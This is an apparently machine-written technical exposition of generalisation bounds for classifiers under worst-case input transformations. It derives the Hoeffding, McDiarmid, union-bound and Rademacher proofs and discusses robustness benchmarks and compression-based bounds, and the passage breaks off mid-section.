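# Generalisation bounds for classifiers under worst-case input transformations: the Hoeffding and McDiarmid proofs and the independence they need

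## The risk to be bounded and the two inequalities

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on a given sample. The classical bounds of statistical learning theory assume that new inputs arrive unaltered from the data source. In a harder version of the problem, an adversary may first alter each input within stated limits, such as by shifting or rotating a picture, changing its pixels slightly, or rewording a text. The error is then measured under the worst permitted alteration of each input, and the bound limits this error on new data in terms of its value on a finite sample. The bound holds except with a small probability fixed in advance. The usual proofs use two inequalities from probability theory, one published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 and the other by Colin McDiarmid in 1989.

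Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs. The network labelled 92.6% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. After a random rotation of up to 30° and a random shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction, it labelled 60.9% correctly. The researchers then tried a grid of 775 combinations (31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts) on every picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. By this measure, its accuracy was 2.8%.

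Newer models still have this weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading vision models of the time. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that multimodal language models, including closed-source ones, still often fail to recognise a rotated character.

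Someone running such a test has n labelled pictures and wants to know the classifier's error on all the pictures outside the sample. This error needs an exact definition, and there are two candidates.

### Two worst-case risks

A clean example is a pair (x, y), an input and its label, drawn from the data distribution D. A classifier h maps inputs to labels. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary has a set T of transformations. Each t in T maps inputs to inputs and is assumed to leave the label unchanged. This assumption restricts T. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a set of rotations for digits has to stop well short of 180°. T can also describe small changes to pixels, with one transformation t(x) = x + v for each permitted perturbation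 v.

For one classifier and one clean example, the worst-case loss is the largest loss that any allowed transformation can produce. Its expected value is the per-example worst-case risk:

$$R_{\text{ex}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{t\in T} \ell(h(t(x)),y)\Big]$$

The symbol sup denotes the least upper bound, which is the maximum when T is finite. Because it is inside the expectation, the adversary sees each input before picking its transformation. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study this risk for an adversary who knows the trained model and may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. The grid search on CIFAR-10 gives an estimate of 97.2% for the same kind of risk under rotations and shifts.

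Other attackers have to commit themselves earlier. Someone who prints an adversarial patch, a sticker meant to confuse any camera that sees it, cannot redesign it for each photograph. The same goes for a single attack prompt that a user attaches to every request to a language model. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, model such attacks with the fixed-transformation worst-case risk:

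$$R_{\text{fix}}(h) = \sup_{t\in T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(t(x)),y)\big]$$

Here the adversary chooses one t for all inputs. An experiment in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) has this form, with only one transformation in play: the same one-pixel shift for every picture, with no search, changed the networks' top answer about 30% of the time. (A changed answer is not quite the same thing as an error, since the original answer may have been wrong.)

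The per-example risk is never smaller than the fixed-transformation risk. For any transformation s in T, the loss under s on each clean example is at most the worst-case loss, because s is one of the options in the maximum. Taking expectations preserves the inequality, so the expected loss under s is at most R_ex(h). This holds for every s, including the one with the largest expected loss, which is the fixed-transformation risk.

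The per-example risk can be much larger than the fixed-transformation risk. Suppose T contains only two transformations, a tilt to the left and a tilt to the right, and the classifier misclassifies one half of the inputs when they are tilted left and only the other half when they are tilted right. An adversary who must choose one tilt for all inputs gets an error rate of 1/2 with either, so the fixed-transformation risk is 1/2. An adversary who sees each input before choosing can always cause an error, so the per-example risk is 1. With k transformations, each causing errors on a separate 1/k of the inputs, the risks are 1/k and 1. The ratio cannot exceed k for any set of k transformations, because the maximum of k losses is at most their sum.

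The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with such a gap. Random rotations and shifts produced an error of 39.1%, and a maximum is never below an average, so some single transformation must produce an error of about 39.1% or higher by itself. The random test does not show how much higher the largest such error is.

On a sample of n clean examples, averages replace the expectations:

$$\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{t\in T}\ell(h(t(x_i)),y_i), \qquad \hat R_{\text{fix}}(h) = \sup_{t\in T}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(t(x_i)),y_i)$$

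Of these two empirical worst-case risks, one is an average of maxima and the other is a maximum of averages. This difference determines which inequality applies directly to each.

### Hoeffding's inequality and McDiarmid's

Hoeffding's inequality concerns sums and averages. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random variables, meaning that the values of some carry no information about the others, and let each Xᵢ lie between constants aᵢ and bᵢ. Write Sₙ for their sum. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, for every s > 0,

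$$P\big(S_n-\mathbb{E}[S_n]\ge s\big)\le \exp\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (b_i-a_i)^2}\right)$$

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. For variables between 0 and 1, setting s = nε shows that the average falls below its expectation by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), the margin that appears in nearly every bound of this kind.

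Independent errors tend to cancel, so an average of independent quantities can stray far from its mean only if many of them err in the same direction. The probability of that shrinks exponentially with their number. The proof uses the expectation of exp(λSₙ) for a positive number λ. Because the variables are independent, this expectation factorises into one term per variable. The range of each variable bounds its term, and the best choice of λ gives the exponent above.

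For a classifier fixed in advance, the n worst-case losses on n independent clean examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1. The 775 versions of one picture depend heavily on one another, but the maximum turns them into a single number, and the inequality needs independence only between examples. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le \hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

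Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random versions of each picture. It was the best of their single-prediction networks on that dataset, but it still failed on 28.85% of test pictures under the grid search. The standard test set has n = 10,000 pictures, so with δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.012. The risk under that grid on new pictures from the same source is therefore at most about 30.1%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 pictures the margin would be 0.039.

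McDiarmid's inequality extends this from averages to other functions of the sample. Hsu (2024), in *COMS 4773*, states it as follows. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent; they need not have the same distribution. Let f be a real-valued function with bounded differences: changing the i-th argument alone, whatever the other arguments are, changes f by at most cᵢ. Then for every ε > 0,

$$P\big(f(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_1,\dots,X_n)]\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right)$$

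We can see why by learning the variables one at a time and revising the forecast of f after each. The forecast starts at the expectation of f and ends at its actual value, so the total deviation is the sum of the n revisions. Given the earlier variables, the ith revision has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. Hoeffding's calculation therefore works on the revisions even if they are not independent.

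Hoeffding's inequality is the special case of McDiarmid's in which f is the average. Replacing one Xᵢ then changes f by at most cᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ)/n. For variables between 0 and 1, every cᵢ is 1/n, so their squares sum to 1/n and the bound is exp(−2nε²), as before.

The empirical fixed-transformation risk is a maximum of averages, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. McDiarmid's inequality does, because replacing one clean example changes each average by at most 1/n, and so changes the largest of them by at most 1/n. The limit on the probability is again exp(−2nε²). McDiarmid's inequality compares the empirical risk with its own expectation, not with R_fix(h). But the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations, which is R_fix(h), so any upper bound on the expected empirical risk is also an upper bound on R_fix(h). A single fixed classifier therefore satisfies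 the same inequality for R_fix as for R_ex, with the same margin.

### Choosing the classifier from the sample

All of this assumes that the classifier was fixed before the sample was drawn. Test pictures not used in training meet this condition, but training pictures do not, and the bound can then fail completely. In an example from *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from there on. The classifier returns the stored label at each sample point and +1 everywhere else. Its error on the sample is 0, but its true error is 1/2, however large the sample. With 10,000 examples, the formula for a fixed classifier would give a "bound" of 1.2%.

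Hoeffding's inequality still holds here for each classifier fixed in advance, so only a small fraction of possible samples are misleading for any one classifier. But the misleading samples differ from one classifier to the next, so a learning rule that uses the sample to choose a classifier can choose one for which that sample is misleading. When the same data both fit and test a classifier, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the fixed-classifier formula as a diagnostic and checks its coverage by simulation.

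Uniform convergence is the standard repair. Let H be the class of all classifiers that the learning rule might output, and let R stand for either worst-case risk. Uniform convergence means that the empirical and true risks are close for every member of H at once:

$$P\Big(\sup_{h\in H}\,|R(h)-\hat R(h)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le\delta$$

On a sample where the empirical risk R̂(h) is within ε of the true risk R(h) for every h in H, the same bound holds for any classifier chosen from H, however it was chosen. Minimising the empirical risk is then a sensible way to choose. Let ĥ have the smallest empirical risk in H and h* the smallest true risk. Then R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε, so the true risk of ĥ is within 2ε of the smallest in H.

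A uniform bound's margin depends on the member of H with the largest gap between its two risks, even if no sensible training run would produce that classifier. If H contains a memorising classifier for every possible sample, it always has a member whose two risks differ by 1/2, however much data there is, so H has to be small in some sense for uniform convergence to hold. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, gives the typical form of the margin, up to a constant factor, as √((C(H) + log(1/δ))/n), where C(H) measures the complexity of H.

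### Three ways to account for the size of a class

For a finite class, the union bound is enough. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The network with 28.85% error above was the best of seven that Engstrom and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, and picking the best after seeing the scores makes the choice depend on the sample. If each of the seven bounds is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/7, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.05, and the margin grows only from 0.012 to 0.016. The general proof for finite classes extends this calculation.

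Counting is useless for an infinite class, such as all settings of a network's weights. Rademacher complexity measures instead how well the class can correlate with random noise on the sample. For a class F of functions and sample points z₁, …, zₙ, it is

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big]$$

where the signs σᵢ are independent and equal +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. This is the empirical version, for one given sample; averaging it over samples gives the version that depends only on the distribution and n. In generalisation bounds the functions f are losses, one for each classifier.

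When n = 2, a single classifier might be fooled by the left tilt on only one example and by the right tilt on only the other. Its losses under the two tilts are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). For three of the four sign combinations, the better pattern scores 1, and for two minus signs both score −1. The mean of the better score is 1/2, and dividing by n gives a Rademacher complexity of 1/4. The classifier's worst-case loss has only the pattern (1, 1), whose mean score is 0, so its complexity is 0. It has more errors but lower complexity because Rademacher complexity reflects the freedom to choose among patterns, not the size of the losses. The proof for infinite classes starts from the largest gap between true and empirical risk over the class and uses McDiarmid's inequality to reach the Rademacher complexity. That gap also changes by at most 1/n when one example changes, as Devroye (1991) notes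 in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation* for the analogous deviation over a class of sets.

The VC dimension of a class of two-valued classifiers, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It depends on the class but not on the data distribution. For example, thresholds on a line output +1 to the right of some cut-off and −1 elsewhere. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one +1 and the right one −1, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in the plane, with either side positive, have VC dimension 3.

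In p dimensions the corresponding linear classifiers have VC dimension d = p + 1, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* uses the following uniform margin for their ordinary, untransformed error:

$$\sqrt{\frac8n\left[d\log\frac{2en}{d}+\log\frac4\delta\right]}$$

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.16 for lines in the plane, compared with 0.012 for one classifier fixed in advance. For linear classifiers on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is about 2.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so that bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), VC bounds for neural networks grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, and are often vacuous when parameters outnumber examples.

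## Finite classes: the proof from Hoeffding's inequality

Let H be a finite list of classifiers, settled before anyone draws the sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the worst-case losses of each h in H separately, as it did for a single fixed classifier:

$$P\big(R_{\text{ex}}(h)-\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

There are |H| such events, one per classifier. By the union bound, the probability that any of them happens is at most |H|exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

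$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The set T does not appear in the margin, because each clean example contributes a single number between 0 and 1 whether the adversary has two tilts, a grid of 775 rotations and shifts, or a continuum of pixel changes. A stronger adversary raises both the true risk and the empirical risk, but the margin between them stays the same.

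This requires the tester to find the maximum. If the search covers only a grid of angles, the bound holds for an adversary restricted to that grid and gives no guarantee for the angles in between. Pixel changes are usually too numerous to list, so testers run a search procedure that may miss the worst one. A fixed search procedure still gives one loss per example, so the bound applies to the risk under that procedure, provided the procedure wasn't tuned on the same test set. The risk under a better search could be much higher.

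### One-sided bounds for a single transformation

The empirical fixed-transformation risk is a maximum of averages, but we can bound the true risk from above without applying Hoeffding's inequality to every pair of a classifier and a transformation. That more obvious approach would put |H||T| inside the logarithm.

For each h, let t_h be the transformation with the largest expected loss. Nobody knows which one it is, but it depends only on h and the data distribution, so drawing the sample cannot change it. The losses of h under t_h are therefore n independent numbers between 0 and 1. Except with probability exp(−2nε²), their average is less than ε below their expectation. That average is also one of the averages over which the empirical risk takes its maximum. Together these facts give

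$$R_{\text{fix}}(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(t_h(x)),y)\big]<\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(h(t_h(x_i)),y_i)+\varepsilon\le\hat R_{\text{fix}}(h)+\varepsilon$$

The proof needs to bound the probability of only one bad event per classifier, so a union bound over H gives the same margin as before, √(log(|H|/δ)/(2n)). This holds even if T is infinite. If no transformation attains the supremum of a classifier's expected loss, the proof uses one whose expected loss is within η of the supremum, then lets η tend to zero.

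The reverse inequality is harder. Suppose we want to show that the empirical risk is not much larger than the true risk. The transformation that looks worst on the sample changes from sample to sample, so the proof has to keep every one of the |T| averages from landing too high. For a single classifier, a union bound over T gives

$$P\big(\hat R_{\text{fix}}(h)-R_{\text{fix}}(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le|T|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

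and hence a margin of √(log(|T|/δ)/(2n)).

In some cases the dependence on log|T| is unavoidable. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, the correct label is always 1, and the classifier outputs the first bit. T contains the 100 cyclic shifts, each of which brings a different bit to the front. Every shift has an expected loss of 1/2, so the fixed-transformation risk is 1/2. On a sample of 10,000 strings, the average loss under each shift has a standard deviation of 0.005. The empirical risk is the largest of these 100 averages, which is about 0.5125 on average. McDiarmid's inequality does not remove this excess, because it only bounds how far the empirical risk falls from its own expectation, which is already about 0.0125 above the fixed-transformation risk.

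A sample estimate that overstates the risk is a safe error when testing a finished classifier. It matters more in training, where it can make the best classifier in H look worse than another.

### The guarantee for the trained classifier

The earlier comparison of ĥ, the classifier in H with the smallest empirical risk, with h*, the one with the smallest true risk, used one margin for each of them. Since ĥ depends on the sample, its margin has to hold for all of H. The other margin only has to hold for h*, which the data distribution determines in advance. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) uses this shortcut for the per-example risk, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the best classifier alone. With a failure probability of δ/2 for each margin, the result for a finite class is

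$$R_{\text{ex}}(\hat h)\le\min_{h\in H}R_{\text{ex}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the fixed-transformation risk, the last term has to cover every transformation of h*:

$$R_{\text{fix}}(\hat h)\le\min_{h\in H}R_{\text{fix}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|T|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If training stops early, at an empirical risk that is γ above the minimum, both right-hand sides grow by γ.

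Montasser and colleagues prove their guarantee for ĥ more simply, by requiring the empirical and true error to be close, in both directions, for every classifier under every transformation. In the finite case, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over 2|H||T| events give a margin of √(log(2|H||T|/δ)/(2n)), and the risk of ĥ is within twice that margin of the best. With 1,000 classifiers, 100 transformations, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the risk of ĥ is within 0.055 of the best, compared with 0.043 for the shortcut using h*. The two-sided bound is looser, but it also covers each classifier's error under each separate transformation, so a tester can report which rotations cause the most errors.

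Either way, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of transformations, k. As Montasser and colleagues explain, a learner who knows the k transformations can apply all of them to each clean example, so the same n examples can be used to compute all k averages. With k unrelated data sources, the learner would need examples from each, and the total would grow in proportion to k.

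Solving the margin for n gives the sample size needed for a margin of ε:

$$n\ge\frac{\log(|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For the two-sided bound, 2|H||T| takes the place of |H|. At δ = 0.05 the formulas give the following figures.

| What the bound covers | Margin at n = 10,000 | Examples for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier tested on held-out data | 0.012 | about 15,000 |
| Any of 1,000 classifiers, upper bound only | 0.022 | about 49,500 |
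| 1,000 classifiers under 100 transformations, both directions | 0.028 | about 76,000 |

At a margin of 0.01, making the class 1,000 times larger adds about 34,500 examples to the required sample, whatever the class's original size. Halving the margin adds more, because it quadruples the required sample.

### Mixtures of classifiers

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) gave an early bound for finite classes in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*. In one of their examples, a company uses a classifier to decide which employees deserve a bonus, and a manager can adjust the performance records within limits. Each input has at most m possible corrupted versions, which the learner knows. The training sample is clean, but at test time the adversary sees the input and picks the corruption, so the risk is the per-example one.

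They contrast this with an earlier model by Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, in which the adversary picks one of m modification rules before seeing the input. An adversary who chooses separately for each input is equivalent to one who picks from a far larger set of rules, one for every way of assigning a corruption to every possible input. If X is the set of inputs, there are up to m^|X| of these rules. A union bound over them would add a term of |X| log m, which is too large to be useful even for black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ of those. The worst rule for a sample applies the worst corruption to each example, so the proof for the per-example risk can take the maximum over corruptions for each example first. This leaves one number per example and avoids the |X| log m term.

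Feige and colleagues treat learning as a zero-sum game in which the learner tries to minimise the expected error and the adversary tries to maximise it. The learner may play a mixture, a probability distribution over H from which it draws a classifier for each prediction. The adversary knows the mixture but not the draw. A mixture can do better than any single classifier. Suppose one classifier in H fails on every picture tilted left, another fails on every picture tilted right, and the adversary can use either tilt. Each classifier alone has a worst-case risk of 1, but a learner who picks between them with a coin flip is wrong only half the time, whichever tilt the adversary chooses.

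This advantage exists only because H is limited. When the learner may use any function, Feige and colleagues show that a single deterministic classifier is optimal. Even that classifier makes errors if two employees with different correct labels can end up with the same altered record, because every classifier is wrong about one of them. A larger sample does not help.

Their learning algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the classifier in H with the smallest error on an ordinary weighted training set. It gives every corruption of every training example a weight of 1 at the start and then repeats three steps:

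1. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 within each example. This is the adversary's current strategy.
2. Call the subroutine to find the classifier with the smallest weighted error.
3. Multiply the weight of each corruption that this classifier got wrong by 1 + η, for a small positive η.

The output is the average of all the classifiers found. Corruptions that keep causing errors gain weight, so later classifiers concentrate on them. For a sample S, Feige and colleagues prove that 4|S| ln m/ε² rounds bring the average within ε of the best mixture on that sample. Their proof uses the total loss over the sample. If we divide that total by |S| to get an error rate, 4 ln m/ε² rounds are enough. The algorithm of Montasser and colleagues for the fixed-transformation risk is similar, but it keeps one weight per transformation for the whole sample, because their adversary must use the same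 transformation on every example. It runs for 8 ln|T|/ε² rounds.

A low error on the sample still has to carry over to new inputs. For this, Feige and colleagues give a sample size of log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴, compared with log(|H|/δ)/(2ε²) for single classifiers. With |H| = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, these are about 1.6 million and 2,000 examples.

The extra factor of 1/ε² comes from approximating mixtures by short averages. There are infinitely many mixtures, so a union bound cannot cover them directly. The proof therefore replaces each mixture with the average of N₀ classifiers drawn at random from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is probably within ε of the full mixture on any given input once N₀ is about log(1/δ)/ε². There are at most |H|^N₀ such averages, and the logarithm of this number is N₀ log|H|, so the union bound needs about N₀ log|H|/ε² examples. The 1/ε² written here is the usual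 one from the sample, and N₀ contributes the extra one.

The logarithms in the proof do not quite add up to the stated result. Multiplying N₀ by log|H| gives log|H| times log(1/δ), where the theorem has their sum. The approximation also works for one corrupted input at a time, while the worst-case loss is a maximum over m of them. Both problems can be fixed by asking the short average to be accurate on all m corruptions at once, for all but a fraction ε of the examples. That takes N₀ of order log(m/ε)/ε², and the sample size becomes of order

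$$\frac{\log|H|\,\log(m/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

So for mixtures, the bound from this proof does depend on the number of corruptions, but only logarithmically. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, later reduced the dependence on ε to 1/ε² by a different method.

### What counts as a finite class

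The simplest finite class is a shortlist of trained models. Suppose someone trains 1,000 networks on one set of data and keeps the one that does best on separate held-out data. Then log|H| is about 6.9, however many weights each network has. The count has to include every model that could have been chosen, even those left out of the published results. None of these models can have used the held-out data in training, because the class would then depend on the sample.

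For the bound to apply to error measured on the training data itself, H has to contain every model that training could have produced. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so this class is finite too. *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) bounds its size. A model with p parameters of B bits each has at most 2^(Bp) settings, so log|H| is at most Bp ln 2. The paper then uses the same proof, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each setting and taking a union bound over all of them. The result holds however well the training algorithm works, so it suits models trained with heuristics.

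A linear classifier that separates animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,073 parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 24,584 bits, so log|H| is about 17,000. With 10,000 examples the margin is 0.92, which is smaller than the 2.7 from the VC dimension but still useless. In general, a margin of 0.1 requires about 35 examples for every bit in the model, so a network with a million 8-bit weights would need about 280 million examples.

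Better results come from sharing out the failure probability unequally. Give each classifier a share P(h), fixed before seeing the sample, so that the shares sum to at most 1. Allow the bound for h to fail with probability δP(h). The total is still at most δ, and the margin for h becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Equal shares of 1/|H| give the earlier bound. The shares can also come from a code that describes each classifier in bits, provided no codeword is the beginning of another. A classifier with a b-bit description can have the share P(h) = 2^(−b), which makes log(1/P(h)) equal to b ln 2. The bound for the classifier that training finds then depends on the length of its description rather than the size of the class, so a huge class does not loosen the bound if training tends to find classifiers with short descriptions.

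Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) built such short descriptions for image networks in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They confined training to a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rounded the coordinates to a few learned levels and compressed the result. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the counting of bits to probability distributions over classifiers. They used a bound of this type to show that the ordinary error on CIFAR-10 is at most 58.2%. Among the earlier bounds they list that also used no data to choose the shares, the best was 90.0%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

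Large language models are harder to describe briefly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) also counts compressed bits, and tries several compression settings, adding a few bits to the count to record which one it used. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), rounding the weights after training leaves the larger models with descriptions too long for any nontrivial bound. Its coding method gives shorter descriptions, with fewer bits per parameter as models grow.

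Much shorter descriptions are possible when training changes only a small part of an existing model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study guardrail models, which are language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. For one with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, they freeze every parameter and train a single extra number per layer, stored in 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would bring the total to 576 bits, but one shared scale brings it to 80. The frozen parameters add no bits, provided that the sample played no part in setting them. Recording which of 1,000 training configurations was used would add 10 bits.

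With 80 bits, log|H| is about 55, and the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 labelled examples is 0.054, compared with 0.14 for 576 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter inequality and obtain non-vacuous bounds on error for unaltered text across five guardrail models and four benchmarks. If an attacker could replace each text with any of a fixed list of rewordings, the tester would score the judge on the worst rewording of each text, and the 80 bits would give the same Hoeffding margin for the per-example risk.

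A held-out test gives the same margin with far less data. For one classifier fixed in advance, about 510 held-out examples are enough for a margin of 0.054, so the tester could set aside about 5% of the 10,000 and train on the rest. Similarly, Lotfi and colleagues found that for image networks, a plain Hoeffding bound on held-out data matched or beat earlier, more elaborate bounds that had used part of the data to choose the shares. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be too scarce to set aside, and that a held-out bound depends only on the test score and the sample size. It therefore cannot show which properties of a model help it generalise. In their experiments, how tight the bounds were depended more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the underlying model.

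## Infinite classes: the proof from McDiarmid's inequality

A union bound cannot handle an infinite class, so the proof applies a single inequality to the largest gap between true and empirical risk over the whole class. That gap is not an average, so the proof needs McDiarmid's inequality rather than Hoeffding's. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the proof for ordinary losses, and the same proof works for worst-case losses with almost no change.

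For each classifier h, write its worst-case loss on a clean example as

$$g_h(x,y)=\sup_{t\in T}\ell(h(t(x)),y)$$

and let G be the class of these functions, one for each h in H. The per-example risk R_ex(h) is then the expectation of g_h, and the empirical risk is its average over the sample. From here on, all the proof needs to know about the transformations is that g_h lies between 0 and 1.

### The proof in five steps

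Step 1. Define the largest gap on a sample S of n clean examples:

$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{h\in H}\big[R_{\text{ex}}(h)-\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)\big]$$

An upper bound on Φ(S) is a margin for every classifier in H at once.

Step 2 replaces one clean example with another. The true risks stay the same. Each empirical risk is an average of n numbers between 0 and 1, only one of which changes, so every gap between a true risk and its empirical risk changes by at most 1/n. The largest gap therefore also changes by at most 1/n.

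Step 3. Apply McDiarmid's inequality to Φ with every cᵢ equal to 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Phi(S)\le\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)]+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The last term is the margin for one classifier fixed in advance, which is 0.012 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The size of the class affects only the expected gap.

Step 4. Bound the expected gap. It involves the true risks, which nobody knows, so the proof replaces them with averages over a second sample S′ of n examples from the same source. As the course chapter *Rademacher complexity* explains, this "ghost sample" exists only in the proof, and nobody has to collect it. Write zᵢ for the ith clean example in S and zᵢ′ for the one in S′. The true risk of h is the expected value of its average loss on S′, and the largest of several expectations is at most the expectation of the largest. Hence

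$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)]\le\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g_h(z_i')-g_h(z_i)\big)\Big]$$

Since zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent and have the same distribution, swapping them changes no probabilities. It only flips the sign of the ith difference. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin flip σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1, without changing the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S,S',\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(g_h(z_i')-g_h(z_i)\big)\Big]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{S,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i g_h(z_i)\Big]$$

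The inequality holds because the right-hand side allows a different best classifier for each of the two samples. The minus sign makes no difference, since −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. The right-hand side is twice the expected Rademacher complexity, 𝔑ₙ(G), which is the average of the sample version 𝔑_S(G) over all samples. Together with step 3 this gives the first final form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

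$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Step 5. Replace the expected complexity, which depends on the unknown distribution, with the complexity on the sample at hand. Changing one example changes 𝔑_S(G) by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it as well. If each of the two applications may fail with probability δ/2, each has a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). The complexity has a coefficient of 2, so its margin counts twice, and the total is three:

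$$R_{\text{ex}}(h)\le\hat R_{\text{ex}}(h)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to the difference Φ(S) − 2𝔑_S(G), replaces log(2/δ) with log(1/δ) and lowers the term to 0.037. This works because the difference changes by at most 3/n when one example changes, and its expectation is at most 0 by step 4.

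*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. It bounds gaps in both directions for functions with values between −b and b. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss puts the losses between −1/2 and 1/2, so b = 1/2, and the paper's confidence term then agrees with the one in step 3.

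The textbook chapter assumes in a footnote that the largest gap is a random variable. This can fail when H is uncountable, and the gap's expectation is then undefined. In their formal proof, Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to many uncountable ones, provided that the loss on each example varies continuously with the classifier's parameters. The extension does not cover the 0–1 loss, which is not continuous. However, classifiers whose weights a computer can store form a countable class, so the first version of the theorem applies to them. The worst-case loss is itself a supremum over T, so it can have the same problem, but only if T is uncountable.

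### The fixed-transformation risk

When the adversary has to use one transformation for all inputs, the gap ranges over pairs of a classifier and a transformation:

$$\Phi_{\text{fix}}(S)=\sup_{h\in H,\,t\in T}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,\ell(h(t(x)),y)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(h(t(x_i)),y_i)\Big]$$

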